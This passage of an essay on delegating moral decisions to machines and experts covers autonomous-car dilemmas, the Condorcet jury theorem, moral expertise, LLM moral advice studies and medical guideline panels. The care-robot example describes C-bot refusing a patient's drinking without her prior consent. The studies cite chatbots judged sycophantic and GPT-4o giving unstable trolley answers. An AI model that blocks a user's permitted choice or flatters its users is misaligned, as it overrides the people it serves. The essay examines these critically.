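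In Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), 55% of participants' reasons for letting the passenger decide appealed to the freedom to make that choice. People who chose lawmakers mostly mentioned impartiality, democratic legitimacy or the need for uniform rules. Few chose manufacturers, and 63% of their reasons concerned the manufacturers' technical expertise. Many people on both sides could agree that engineers understand the car best, but they disagreed about whether that expertise should determine who decides.

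Millar does not think a bigger majority would solve the problem. He writes that even if 99% of users wanted the car to sacrifice the child, designers would not have the moral authority to program that choice into every car. With a million owners, 10,000 would be riding in cars set to kill a child to save them, against their wishes.

The same reasoning counts against a consensus of experts. If 99% of the people who will use the cars cannot authorise designers to choose the answer for the other 1%, it is hard to see how 99% of experts, a much smaller group, could. The experts might have an advantage if their agreement showed that the answer was correct, but a hard case has no correct answer.

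### What a nurse may decide

Millar accepts some decisions that professionals make without asking. Once an intensive-care patient has consented to a course of treatment, a nurse can choose and give a range of drugs without asking again, provided she stays within the standard of care, the level of practice her profession expects. If the course of treatment changes, someone has to consult the patient or the patient's proxy again. Millar's dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making In Robotics* (2015), also draws distinctions of this kind, offering a "rudimentary taxonomy of delegation" to separate permissible automated decisions from impermissible ones.

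The nurse relies on both the patient's consent and the profession's norms. The consent gives her the right to act, and the norms specify what the patient has consented to. A nurse who gives the standard drugs to a competent patient who has refused treatment wrongs that patient, even if she follows every norm about doses. A nurse whose patient has consented also wrongs the patient if she tries a combination of drugs that she invented, because the patient agreed to ordinary competent care and not to an experiment.

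Even the norm that doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies without consent is a substitute for the patient's wishes when nobody can ask her. Doctors commonly justify this treatment by assuming that she would want them to save her life, and that justification fails if they discover that she has refused the treatment in advance.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a detail. Suppose two doses of a painkiller are both within the standard of care. The higher dose would remove a dying patient's pain, and the lower would leave her alert enough to talk to her children. The nurse may see this as a routine choice of dose, but it could be the most important decision the patient has left. Even if the profession has a norm for such a choice, that doesn't mean the patient has delegated it as a detail.

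Designers may be even more likely than nurses to overlook this. Millar points out that we usually let engineers decide a great deal about their products, so most engineers might regard what happened to Jane, Mia and Sarah as perfectly acceptable. The nurse example suggests asking what each user agreed to.

- **The defibrillator.** A patient who agrees to the implant can reasonably leave it to her doctors to set how fast a rhythm must be before the device responds. Whether it should keep giving shocks when she is dying is a new question about her treatment. Her original consent may well not cover it, since most patients in the studies mentioned earlier had not discussed deactivation with a professional.
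- **The care robot.** Mia agreed to let C-bot help her at home, and its refusal surprised her. In the design tool that he proposes, Millar compares C-bot to a home-care nurse, who may recommend drinking less but does not normally control how much a patient drinks. If the company had explained the limit while Mia could still choose to stay in hospital, it would have a better claim to her consent.
- **The car.** Buyers can leave braking distances to engineers. There is no comparable standard of care for choosing between a passenger and a child, and even if there were, the buyer could not consent on the child's behalf.

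### When the choice affects someone else

The child in the tunnel raises a problem for the claim that users should decide. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether a machine should act as a proxy for its user or for the designers and regulators who control many machines at once. She points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if that choice was legitimately theirs to make. Millar therefore assumes that the decision in the tunnel belongs to Sarah, when he needs to show that it does.

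Sarah's right to make decisions about her own life plausibly gives much stronger support to a car setting that sacrifices her than to one that sacrifices other people. If she would rather die than have her car kill a child, she has a strong claim that the car should not save her against her will. But if she would rather live, respect for her autonomy does not explain why she may have the car kill the child.

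Millar might reply that designers should consider everyone whose moral situation the machine affects, a group he calls "moral users". He uses the idea to include Jane's partner and her doctors, and it seems to cover the child too. But if the child is a moral user, respecting users no longer means letting the passenger decide.

There are also practical reasons for a common rule. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that owners who choose their own settings may all choose selfish ones, even though everyone would prefer all cars to have more altruistic settings. In that case, a mandatory setting would give owners the outcome they prefer but cannot bring about individually.

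Thoma's examples show that users and regulators can reasonably want different things even without such a problem. Suppose a machine has to send a rescue team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second accident would save 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose to save one person for certain, and Thoma thinks this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

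Suppose a regulator has to set one policy for 100 separate choices of this kind. Always taking the certain option saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. For the regulator, a policy of always taking the certain option looks hard to defend.

In a similar case from Thoma, a car that stays in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, while changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such choices, however, staying would kill 300 people on average, while changing lanes would kill 200 on average and have only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

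Experts have more to offer a regulator in these cases, because they can calculate a policy's effects across many machines, and almost everyone would accept that fewer deaths are better if nothing else differs. But this helps only when the difficulty comes from risk. In 1,000 tunnel cases, the choice is between 1,000 children and 1,000 passengers, and repetition makes neither policy better. Regulators may have a better claim than designers to settle the tunnel case, because their public role makes them accountable to the public. Experts do not gain that claim by agreeing with one another.

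Thoma does not think that machines should always act for regulators. Doing so would impose choices that many users reasonably reject, in areas where neither governments nor technology companies used to have such control. If machines follow their users' caution instead, more people will almost certainly die. That danger is much less relevant to Jane, because switching off her defibrillator puts no stranger at risk. She therefore has a much stronger case than Sarah for making the decision herself.

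### Should machines take tragic choices off our hands?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks the lack of a good answer can be a reason to delegate. He writes about tragic choices, in which moral obligations or values conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may still feel that she failed the other, however carefully she chose. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher compares this to a conflict between two desires. If you spend the summer on holiday in Aruba, you may still wish you had taken a visiting fellowship in New York.

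In a tragic choice, you fail someone whatever you choose, but a choice can be hard in Chang's sense without being tragic. Choosing between sorbet and pie can be hard, for example, though you fail no one by picking either.

People sometimes cope with tragic choices by convincing themselves that there is no conflict, or by making the decision and living with the guilt. They can also pass the decision to someone else, but then that person may suffer. Danaher's example is the people who review disturbing posts for Facebook so that its users don't have to see them. A machine could make a tragic choice without distress, at least with present technology. He argues that to gain the full benefit, we have to accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the choice, neither the machine nor the people who handed the decision over.

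An obvious objection to delegating a hard moral choice to a machine is that the people who delegate it remain responsible for doing so. Danaher discusses a version by Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when every way of making the choice directly would leave some obligation unmet. For example, two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may do well to let an arbitrator decide.

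The example supports delegation, but both farmers have agreed to the arbitrator, whereas patients who lose treatment under the hospital's budget have not agreed to the machine. Relieving managers of guilt is a real benefit, since guilt can be painful and undeserved, but it does not give them the right to decide for these patients. Any such right must come from elsewhere, such as a public mandate to run the hospital.

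Danaher would delegate only when people are confident that the machine is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-offs. But reliability is hard to define when there is no correct trade-off. The hospital could check that the machine never chooses a plainly worse budget and that it treats similar patients alike, but two machines could pass both tests and still fund different treatments. Danaher adds that an opaque system is sometimes preferable, because making the trade-offs explicit brings back the burden that delegation was supposed to remove. Opacity may be easier on the managers, but a patient who loses treatment could reasonably want to know what the hospital gave up and why.

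When claims are evenly matched, a lottery would spare people the decision, as a machine would, without requiring experts to rank the claims. Danaher accepts lotteries in some cases but prefers reasoned decisions when there are many considerations or they are less evenly balanced. Those decisions require someone to choose how much each consideration counts, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

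His argument is more convincing when the person with the right to decide doesn't want to make the decision. A dying patient may find the decision about her defibrillator unbearable, or may not want to leave it to her daughter. She could ask her doctors to follow the cardiologists' consensus, and a designer could offer that as a setting. The experts' agreement would then determine when the shocks stop, but only because she had chosen to rely on it, and she could change her mind while she was still able to.

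## When is agreement among experts a reason to think they are right?

A patient who asks her doctors to follow the cardiologists' consensus may only want to avoid a painful decision, or she may also think that many cardiologists are less likely to be wrong than she or the one doctor at her bedside. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that this reasoning is sound under certain conditions.

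### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct, and adopts whichever gets more votes. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%. He also assumed that the members are independent, meaning that if one of them is right, the others are no more or less likely to be right. On these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 100%.

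The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Any single toss may be wrong, but over many tosses the right side will almost certainly come up more often.

With eleven experts, a majority means at least six. If each expert is right with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* experts out of eleven. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of these chances for *k* from 6 to 11. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and the patient would do better to ask one expert (40%) or toss a fair coin (50%).

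If experts are only slightly better than chance, it takes many of them to make their majority vote reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a group whose members are each right 60% of the time needs 17 members for its majority to be right more than 80% of the time. At 55% it needs 71 members, and at 51% it needs 1,771.

A larger group can also be less accurate than a smaller one if its members differ in ability. Suppose one specialist is right 90% of the time, and two general doctors are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote among the three is right about 79% of the time, so a patient who can tell which doctor is the specialist should listen only to that doctor.

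### Why independence is hard to get

A secret ballot stops experts from influencing one another's votes, but it does not make them independent. They may have read the same studies, learned the same concepts and used the same methods. When one of these leads an expert to make a mistake, others are likely to make it too.

Suppose doctors rely on the same published studies, which point to the right answer on 80% of questions and mislead on the other 20%. Each doctor is right 80% of the time when the studies are sound and 20% of the time when they mislead, or 68% overall. A majority of eleven such doctors is right about 79% of the time. Adding more doctors can't raise this above 80%, because the majority of a large group nearly always gives the answer the studies support.

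Experts can also copy one another. The Encyclopedia describes a model in which each member copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges independently. In the table, one of the eleven experts is the leader, perhaps the teacher who trained the rest.

| How the eleven experts form their views | Each expert is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 70% | 92% |
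| Ten each copy the leader half the time | 70% | 73% |
| Ten always copy the leader | 70% | 70% |
| All independently | 40% | 25% |

If the others always copy the leader, asking all eleven is no better than asking the leader alone, and if they copy half the time, it is only slightly better. The patient would do better with three independent experts, whose majority would be right about 78% of the time.

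When experts discuss a question, as cardiologists do when they meet to write a consensus statement, they share evidence that only some of them had before, and each may become more likely to be right. But they also have more sources in common afterward, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been before the meeting. The statement should therefore count as one well-informed opinion, with little added for each extra signature.

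### What the votes can't reveal

Suppose the patient learns only that eleven experts voted 8 to 3. The patient cannot tell from this vote whether the experts are usually right or usually wrong. If they judge independently, the probability of an 8 to 3 split is about 26% whether each expert is right 70% of the time or only 30% of the time. When such a split occurs, the majority is right almost 99% of the time in the first case and about 1% of the time in the second.

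A unanimous vote can be little better evidence than one expert's opinion, because it may be a sign that the experts are copying a leader. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will all agree only about 2% of the time, while experts who copy a leader always agree. If the patient began by thinking that independence and copying were equally likely, a unanimous vote should make her about 98% confident that the experts are copying. If the leader is also right 70% of the time, she should then be only about 71% confident in their answer, barely more than if she had asked the leader alone.

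Still, she shouldn't distrust every unanimous panel. If a question is so easy that each expert is right 99% of the time, eleven independent experts will usually agree. She has to know how the experts formed their views and how often people like them have been right about similar questions, and she can't learn either from the vote.

### When experience makes experts reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they began writing a paper together. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and good feedback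 to learn them.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They had seen many sick babies and had soon found out which ones were infected. They could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and found that they were using cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

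Long-term political forecasting does not meet the regularity condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts over many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex to predict that far ahead.

Feedback can also mislead experts about their own skill. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them. When they developed typhoid, his record seemed to confirm that he had a gift for diagnosis.

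Experts usually can't tell by introspection that they lack skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could predict how each candidate would do, and still felt this way after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. People's confidence depends largely on how well their information fits together, so thin, repetitive evidence can make them very confident. A panel whose members are all certain may therefore be no more reliable than one whose members hesitate.

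Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that sorted professions by how well experienced members perform. Astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges did well. Court judges and college admissions officers did poorly, and both make decisions that involve the kinds of trade-off discussed earlier. Doctors and nurses appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not others. Kahneman and Klein think such "fractionated expertise" is normal, so it may make sense to assess experts' skill at each part of a decision separately.

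Some parts of moral decisions meet both conditions. A palliative care nurse can learn to predict which patients will be in severe pain the next day, because she will see whether she was right. A surgeon can learn which patients are likely to regret an operation, if someone asks patients six months later and tells the surgeon their answers.

But regret is an unreliable sign of a wrong choice, because people often come to accept whatever happened to them and no patient experiences both options. The feedback is even worse for a doctor who leaves a dying patient's defibrillator on. The doctor may hear that the device fired and caused distress, but will never learn whether the patient thought the chance of more time was worth it. A member of a hospital ethics committee does get regular feedback, but mostly about which recommendations colleagues accept. This may make the member very good at predicting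 colleagues, but if the colleagues are wrong, the feedback could be as misleading as the physician's typhoid cases.

### Are there moral experts?

Condorcet's theorem also requires that one answer be correct before anyone votes. The correct answer to a moral question could depend on facts independent of all human attitudes, but the Encyclopedia notes that a standard people have constructed would also be enough, as long as their society settled on it beforehand. Someone who denies that moral questions have correct answers in either sense cannot apply the theorem to them.

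If moral questions have correct answers, some people may be better at finding them. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that moral philosophers have several advantages. They are trained to reason and to notice bad arguments, they understand moral concepts and the structure of moral debates, and they can think about these questions full time, while most people have to fit them around a job. Philosophers can still be wrong, but it would be surprising if skill and time made no difference.

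One reason for doubt is that the experts disagree. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, point out that experts seldom agree on questions of value, whereas in science we expect them to agree on the key facts and take their agreement as a sign of truth. For example, nearly all data scientists will agree on certain mathematical limits of their models, but presumably fewer would agree that a model's accuracy matters more than people's ability to understand it. Such disagreement makes it hard for outsiders to know whom to trust, though it doesn't by itself show that nobody is an expert, because one side may be right.

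The philosopher Sarah McGrath has identified a deeper problem, which is that we have no independent way to check who is a good moral judge. You can find a good weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology, by writing down the forecasts and seeing whether it rains. But you have to compare a moral judge's verdicts with what you already believe is right, so you will tend to pick someone who agrees with you.

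Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians classified 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. Lewis Goldberg then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' approaches consistently. Goldberg could discover this only because he could compare both sets of judgments with diagnoses that someone else had already made. A model that imitated a moral philosopher would also be more consistent than the philosopher, but nobody has a list of correct verdicts to show whether it was right more often.

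In a 2011 article in *Bioethics*, David Archard rejects several familiar objections to moral expertise, including the one from disagreement. His own objection is that philosophers ultimately test their theories against common-sense morality, the basic moral precepts that ordinary people know and live by. For example, philosophers reject any theory that implies torturing someone for fun is fine. So on the basics they rely on knowledge that everybody has, and have no special standing to correct it. In a 2014 reply, *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, John-Stewart Gordon argues that Archard's appeal to common-sense morality fails.

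Gordon's side seems right that expertise can start from common knowledge. Linguists test their theories of English grammar against what ordinary speakers find acceptable, and still know far more about grammar than most speakers do. But linguists are not much better than other native speakers at judging whether a simple sentence sounds right. Similarly, a philosopher may be much better at noticing that two policies are inconsistent, or that an argument for one of them would also justify something terrible, without being any better at judging how much pain is worth an extra week of life. On this view, moral expertise is fractionated too. It would cover much of an ethics committee's work, but perhaps not the choice of a trade-off weight.

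### Do philosophers judge cases more steadily?

Even without a list of correct moral answers, researchers can test whether something irrelevant changes people's judgments. For example, the order in which someone reads two stories does not affect what is right in either.

In two famous stories, which *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) calls Switch and Push, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you act. In Switch, you can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Many people approve of switching but disapprove of pushing. Philosophers often explain the difference by the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that causing a death can be permissible as a side effect of doing good but not as the means. People may be less ready to approve of switching if they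 have just condemned pushing.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave stories in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. The stories concerned double effect, moral luck and the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The order changed the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some seem to have adjusted their principles to fit judgments that depended on the order.

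Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether philosophers are less biased when they take more time to answer. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the story and different ways of describing it. The study used the boxcar problem and a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the original puzzle, people choose between a certain result and a gamble, and many reverse their choice when "200 people will be saved" is reworded as "400 people will die", which describes the same outcome. The wording and the order influenced philosophers at least as much as other academics, and the delay made no difference. The effects were no smaller among those who said they already knew the boxcar problem, had a settled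 view on it, or were experts on the issues it raises.

These results undermine the idea that training protects people from this kind of error, but they don't show that philosophers are usually wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% approve of switching when they read that story first and 50% when they read it second. Then at least 20% would have answered differently if they had read the stories in the other order, but the remaining 80% might all have had good reasons for their answers. Order effects also make a panel's judgments less independent if every member reads the same cases in the same order, because the order pushes all of them in the same direction.

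According to Tobia and colleagues, philosophers would need intuitions that are both different from and better than other people's to be experts in moral intuition. The experiments are evidence against philosophers' intuitions being steadier, but their intuitions could still be better in other ways. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* acknowledges that later work has confirmed the order effects, but treats the question of expertise as far from settled because so few effects have been tested on moral philosophers. A philosopher who spends months on a report with colleagues also has chances to correct mistakes that participants in an online experiment don't get.

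Philosophers also disagree about the boxcar. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, more respondents favoured switching than opposed it, and more opposed pushing than favoured it, but there was no consensus in either case. A designer who wanted to adopt the experts' answer would have to decide how large a majority was enough.

### High ratings for a machine's moral advice

Recent experiments instead test whether people regard a language model as a moral expert. They usually compare the model with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times* column The Ethicist.

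In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 of these dilemmas. According to Scientific American, the raters found the advice of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

Results from people with more experience of ethics are less decisive. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared Appiah's advice on 20 dilemmas with that of GPT-4, an older model. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 respondents from a panel of academics and clergy. None of them knew who had written the advice. When they rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale, GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher (95% confidence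 interval: −0.26 to 0.48). When they chose between two pieces of advice, they preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The expert panel preferred it in 55.5%, but only eleven panel members made this choice, and the result is compatible with a clear preference for either side.

Meincke and colleagues then tested how much the label matters. They showed another group both pieces of advice with the sources marked, and people chose the machine's 46.8% of the time. A separate group saw the same texts without labels and chose it 53.7% of the time. The advice was identical, so its quality can't explain the difference of about seven points. Four studies with 2,604 participants, reported in *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, also found that people trusted machine advisers less than human ones. Participants who agreed with a machine's decision still expected to disagree with it more in future.

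Style may explain part of the machine's success. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university undergraduates. A published reply is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to make the styles more alike, but they acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together.

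Even if the styles matched perfectly, the problem McGrath raised would remain. Raters can compare the advice only with their own moral views, so a high rating shows that the advice seemed right to them. Having 900 raters doesn't solve this, because if most people are inclined to trust fluent and considerate prose, that inclination affects all the ratings. Raters may also be looking for something other than accuracy. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that people expect moral experts to be good as well as knowledgeable, and an adviser can seem kind but be mistaken.

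A model can also receive good ratings even if its judgments are unstable. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that GPT-4o, when asked 1,000 times whether to divert the trolley, answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. A person who asked once could have received well-written advice either way. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2% of the time, but these nearly unanimous answers all came from one model with one training history, so they should not be counted as 1,000 independent expert opinions.

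People who trust an adviser more don't necessarily act on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups.

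### Should anyone defer on a moral question?

Moral deference means adopting a moral judgment because someone else holds it. Many people find this odd even when the other person is reliable. Few people would object if you took a friend's word on which mushrooms are poisonous, but something seems to be missing if you believe that eating meat is wrong only because a clever friend told you so, and you can't say why it is wrong.

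Alison Hills thinks you can get moral knowledge by taking a reliable friend's word, but that this alone can't give you moral understanding, which is the ability to grasp why something is right or wrong and to apply those reasons to new cases. Hills holds that we need this understanding to act well for the right reasons, so we have reason to think moral questions through for ourselves and to treat other people's views as advice.

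David Enoch defends deference by pointing to the people a mistake would harm. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to override a confused patient's refusal of treatment, and knows that a colleague judges such cases better. If she relies on her own judgment anyway, she puts the patient at greater risk of being wronged so that she can have the satisfaction of working it out herself. Enoch thinks avoiding that risk can matter more than the doctor's moral achievement.

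Enoch's argument is convincing when the doctor knows that her colleague is more reliable, but this is hard to know without an independent check. Hills's argument matters less to a designer than it may seem, because a defibrillator has no moral understanding whether or not its designer consults experts, and the patient cares more about what it does than about whether the designer has become wiser. Still, designers who copy the experts' conclusion without their reasons won't know how the device should respond in a case that the experts never discussed.

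Deferring to a machine raises a further difficulty. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it, and that machines can't take responsibility for anything. They conclude that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe or do something only if a person accepts responsibility for it. This seems too strong for factual matters, where a good record could give us a reason to trust a device that nobody vouches for. It is more plausible for moral advice, where there is no record of correct verdicts to rely on, so anyone who wants to test the advice has to ask for reasons, and somebody has to be answerable for them.

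### Missing studies, disputed weights and unranked options

When researchers could do a study but haven't, expert consensus can be a good estimate of what they would find, provided the experts have had useful feedback. Cardiologists often hear from living patients how much the shocks hurt, so their agreement about the pain deserves a lot of trust. Their agreement about how often devices fire in a patient's last hours would deserve less, because they rarely get that feedback and could be relying on a few memorable deaths and what colleagues say.

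Consensus on a trade-off weight is much weaker evidence. The experts may well be right about the facts behind it, but nobody can check whether, on the purely moral part, the panel is more like the one that is right 92% of the time or the one that is right 25% of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree have little else in common. If cardiologists, patients, nurses and clergy of several faiths all think that a missed illness is worse than five false alarms, they are less likely to share a mistake than eleven cardiologists from the same hospital. A person who is unsure about the weight therefore has some reason to move towards theirs. A person who has thought carefully and still disagrees has less reason to, and may fairly ask what the others have noticed.

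In a hard case, the theorem can't show which option to choose, though it could apply to the question of whether the case is hard. An even split wouldn't settle that question, because experts who are guessing also split evenly when there is a correct answer. Unanimous support for one option wouldn't show that it was better, either. If the case is hard, the experts must agree for some other reason, such as shared training, a common religion or a fear of lawsuits.

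## What do medicine and law do when studies give no answer?

Doctors have to treat patients whether or not anyone has done the right study. Medicine has therefore developed ways of giving advice when there is little evidence, and courts have had to decide how far following that advice protects a doctor whose patient comes to harm.

### How guideline panels handle weak evidence

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that more than 110 organisations have endorsed. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty runs from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from observational studies as low, and the panel adjusts the rating if, for example, the studies conflict or include too few patients. The recommendation is either strong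 or weak.

*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains the strength of a recommendation by what fully informed patients would choose. Doctors can infer from a strong recommendation that all or almost all of these patients would want the treatment, and from a weak one that most would but a minority would not, typically because their values differ. This helps panels when the weights are disputed. In the earlier example, the diagnostic machine was the better choice for everyone whose trade-off weight was between 8 and 20. A panel that knew all patients' weights were in that range could strongly recommend the machine without deciding which weight was right. If patients' weights ran from 3 to 10, even perfect trials would support only a weak recommendation.

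Panels should generally not make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence, because if they are unsure how much good a treatment does, they can hardly be sure that the good outweighs the harm. But they sometimes do. The grading table in *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19* includes a grade, 1C, for strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence. *Therapeutic management of axial spondyloarthritis*, a Spanish rheumatology guideline on inflammation of the spine, allowed them when the benefits clearly outweighed the harms, or when a statement reflected "widely accepted standards of care". The second ground is worrying because it lets an expert norm replace evidence, and a standard may be widely accepted only because earlier guidelines recommended it.

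Some advice, such as checking a patient's name before giving blood, hardly needs a study, and nobody would run a trial to test it. GRADE panels can issue such advice as a good practice statement. In *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, which covers a form of lung failure, the panel considered such a statement when it was confident of the benefit without a formal search, or when collecting the indirect evidence would have been difficult and unproductive. It labelled the evidence "ungraded" and required 90% of its members to vote in favour. When it had too little evidence for a good practice statement, it could describe what doctors currently do under the heading "In our practice", which it did not intend as a recommendation. A model trained on doctors' past decisions loses this distinction, because it learns common practice whether or not anyone was willing to recommend it.

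### How a panel measures its own disagreement

In the 1980s, the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a method for deciding which patients should have a particular procedure. According to *ESSKA consensus initiative*, an account for surgeons, a core group first reviews the literature and lists scenarios with different patient symptoms, histories and test results. Panellists then rate the procedure for each scenario from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 to 3 means that doctors should not perform it, 4 to 6 that it is questionable, and 7 to 9 that they should. The panel meets to discuss the ratings, but *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains that RAND panels measure consensus without requiring it.

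The result depends on the median rating and on how far apart the panellists' ratings are. Under the rules for nine-member panels in *Accelerating diagnosis of degenerative cervical myelopathy through improved education*, a panel disagrees if at least three members rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three others rate it 7 to 9. Without disagreement, the procedure is classed as appropriate if the median is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. In all other cases, it is classed as uncertain.

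| Nine ratings | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Uncertain |
| 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain, because the panel disagrees |
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |

The top two panels get the same label for different reasons. Everyone on the first panel finds the choice finely balanced, which could mean the case is hard. Most members of the second are confident but contradict one another, perhaps because they weigh the harms differently. The third panel differs from the second only because one person moved from 2 to 4, but that changes the label to "appropriate" even though a third of the panel did not endorse the procedure. A designer who receives only the label can't see these differences, so it is worth asking for the full set of ratings.

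Panels have also used the method on questions that are partly moral. In *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations for improving understanding*, 14 people rated recommendations for getting consent from participants in clinical studies. Five represented patients and three were ethics experts, and a mixed panel like this is less likely to share one profession's mistakes. In the first round, the panel rated 34 recommendations appropriate, 19 uncertain and none inappropriate.

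### How much of cardiology rests on opinion

Cardiology societies use their own scales for evidence and recommendations. Level A evidence comes from several randomised trials or from analyses that combine them, level B from a single trial or large non-randomised studies, and level C mainly from expert opinion. Recommendations range from Class I to Class III, and Class I is the strongest in favour.

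Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) examined the levels of evidence behind recommendations in 51 current guideline documents from the American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and Europe. According to Physician's Weekly, they found that 8.5% of the 2,930 recommendations in the American documents were supported by level A evidence, 50.0% by level B and 41.5% by level C.

A newer and larger count, *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), covered nearly 11,000 recommendations in 76 European and American guidelines from 2013 to 2024. The results were not much more encouraging, with 14.1% of recommendations at level A and 46.0% at level C, and they did not improve over the twelve years. The European societies relied on level C for about half of their recommendations and the American ones for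 about 35%. Guidelines on heart rhythm, the field that includes defibrillators, were among those with the least level A evidence. *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines* reports that 186 of 208 recommendations in a 2025 European guideline on heart disease in pregnancy were at level C.

These figures slightly overstate the role of opinion. Gomes and colleagues describe level C as expert opinion alone, but the European definition, which *Brazilian guidelines on chronic venous disease* reproduces, also includes small studies, retrospective studies and registries. A low level of evidence doesn't make a recommendation wrong, since a panel may be right about something nobody has tested.

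A designer should be more troubled by how confidently the societies write. Gomes and colleagues found that 48.9% of the recommendations were in Class I. Even if every level A recommendation were in that class, about 70% of Class I recommendations would still lack the best evidence. The European definition of Class I allows this because it requires "evidence and/or general agreement" that a treatment helps. Software that enforced every Class I recommendation would treat those that cardiologists merely agree on the same as those tested in thousands of patients.

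### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and killed the patient

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed those beats. It seemed to follow that the drugs would save lives, and *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that doctors often prescribed them.

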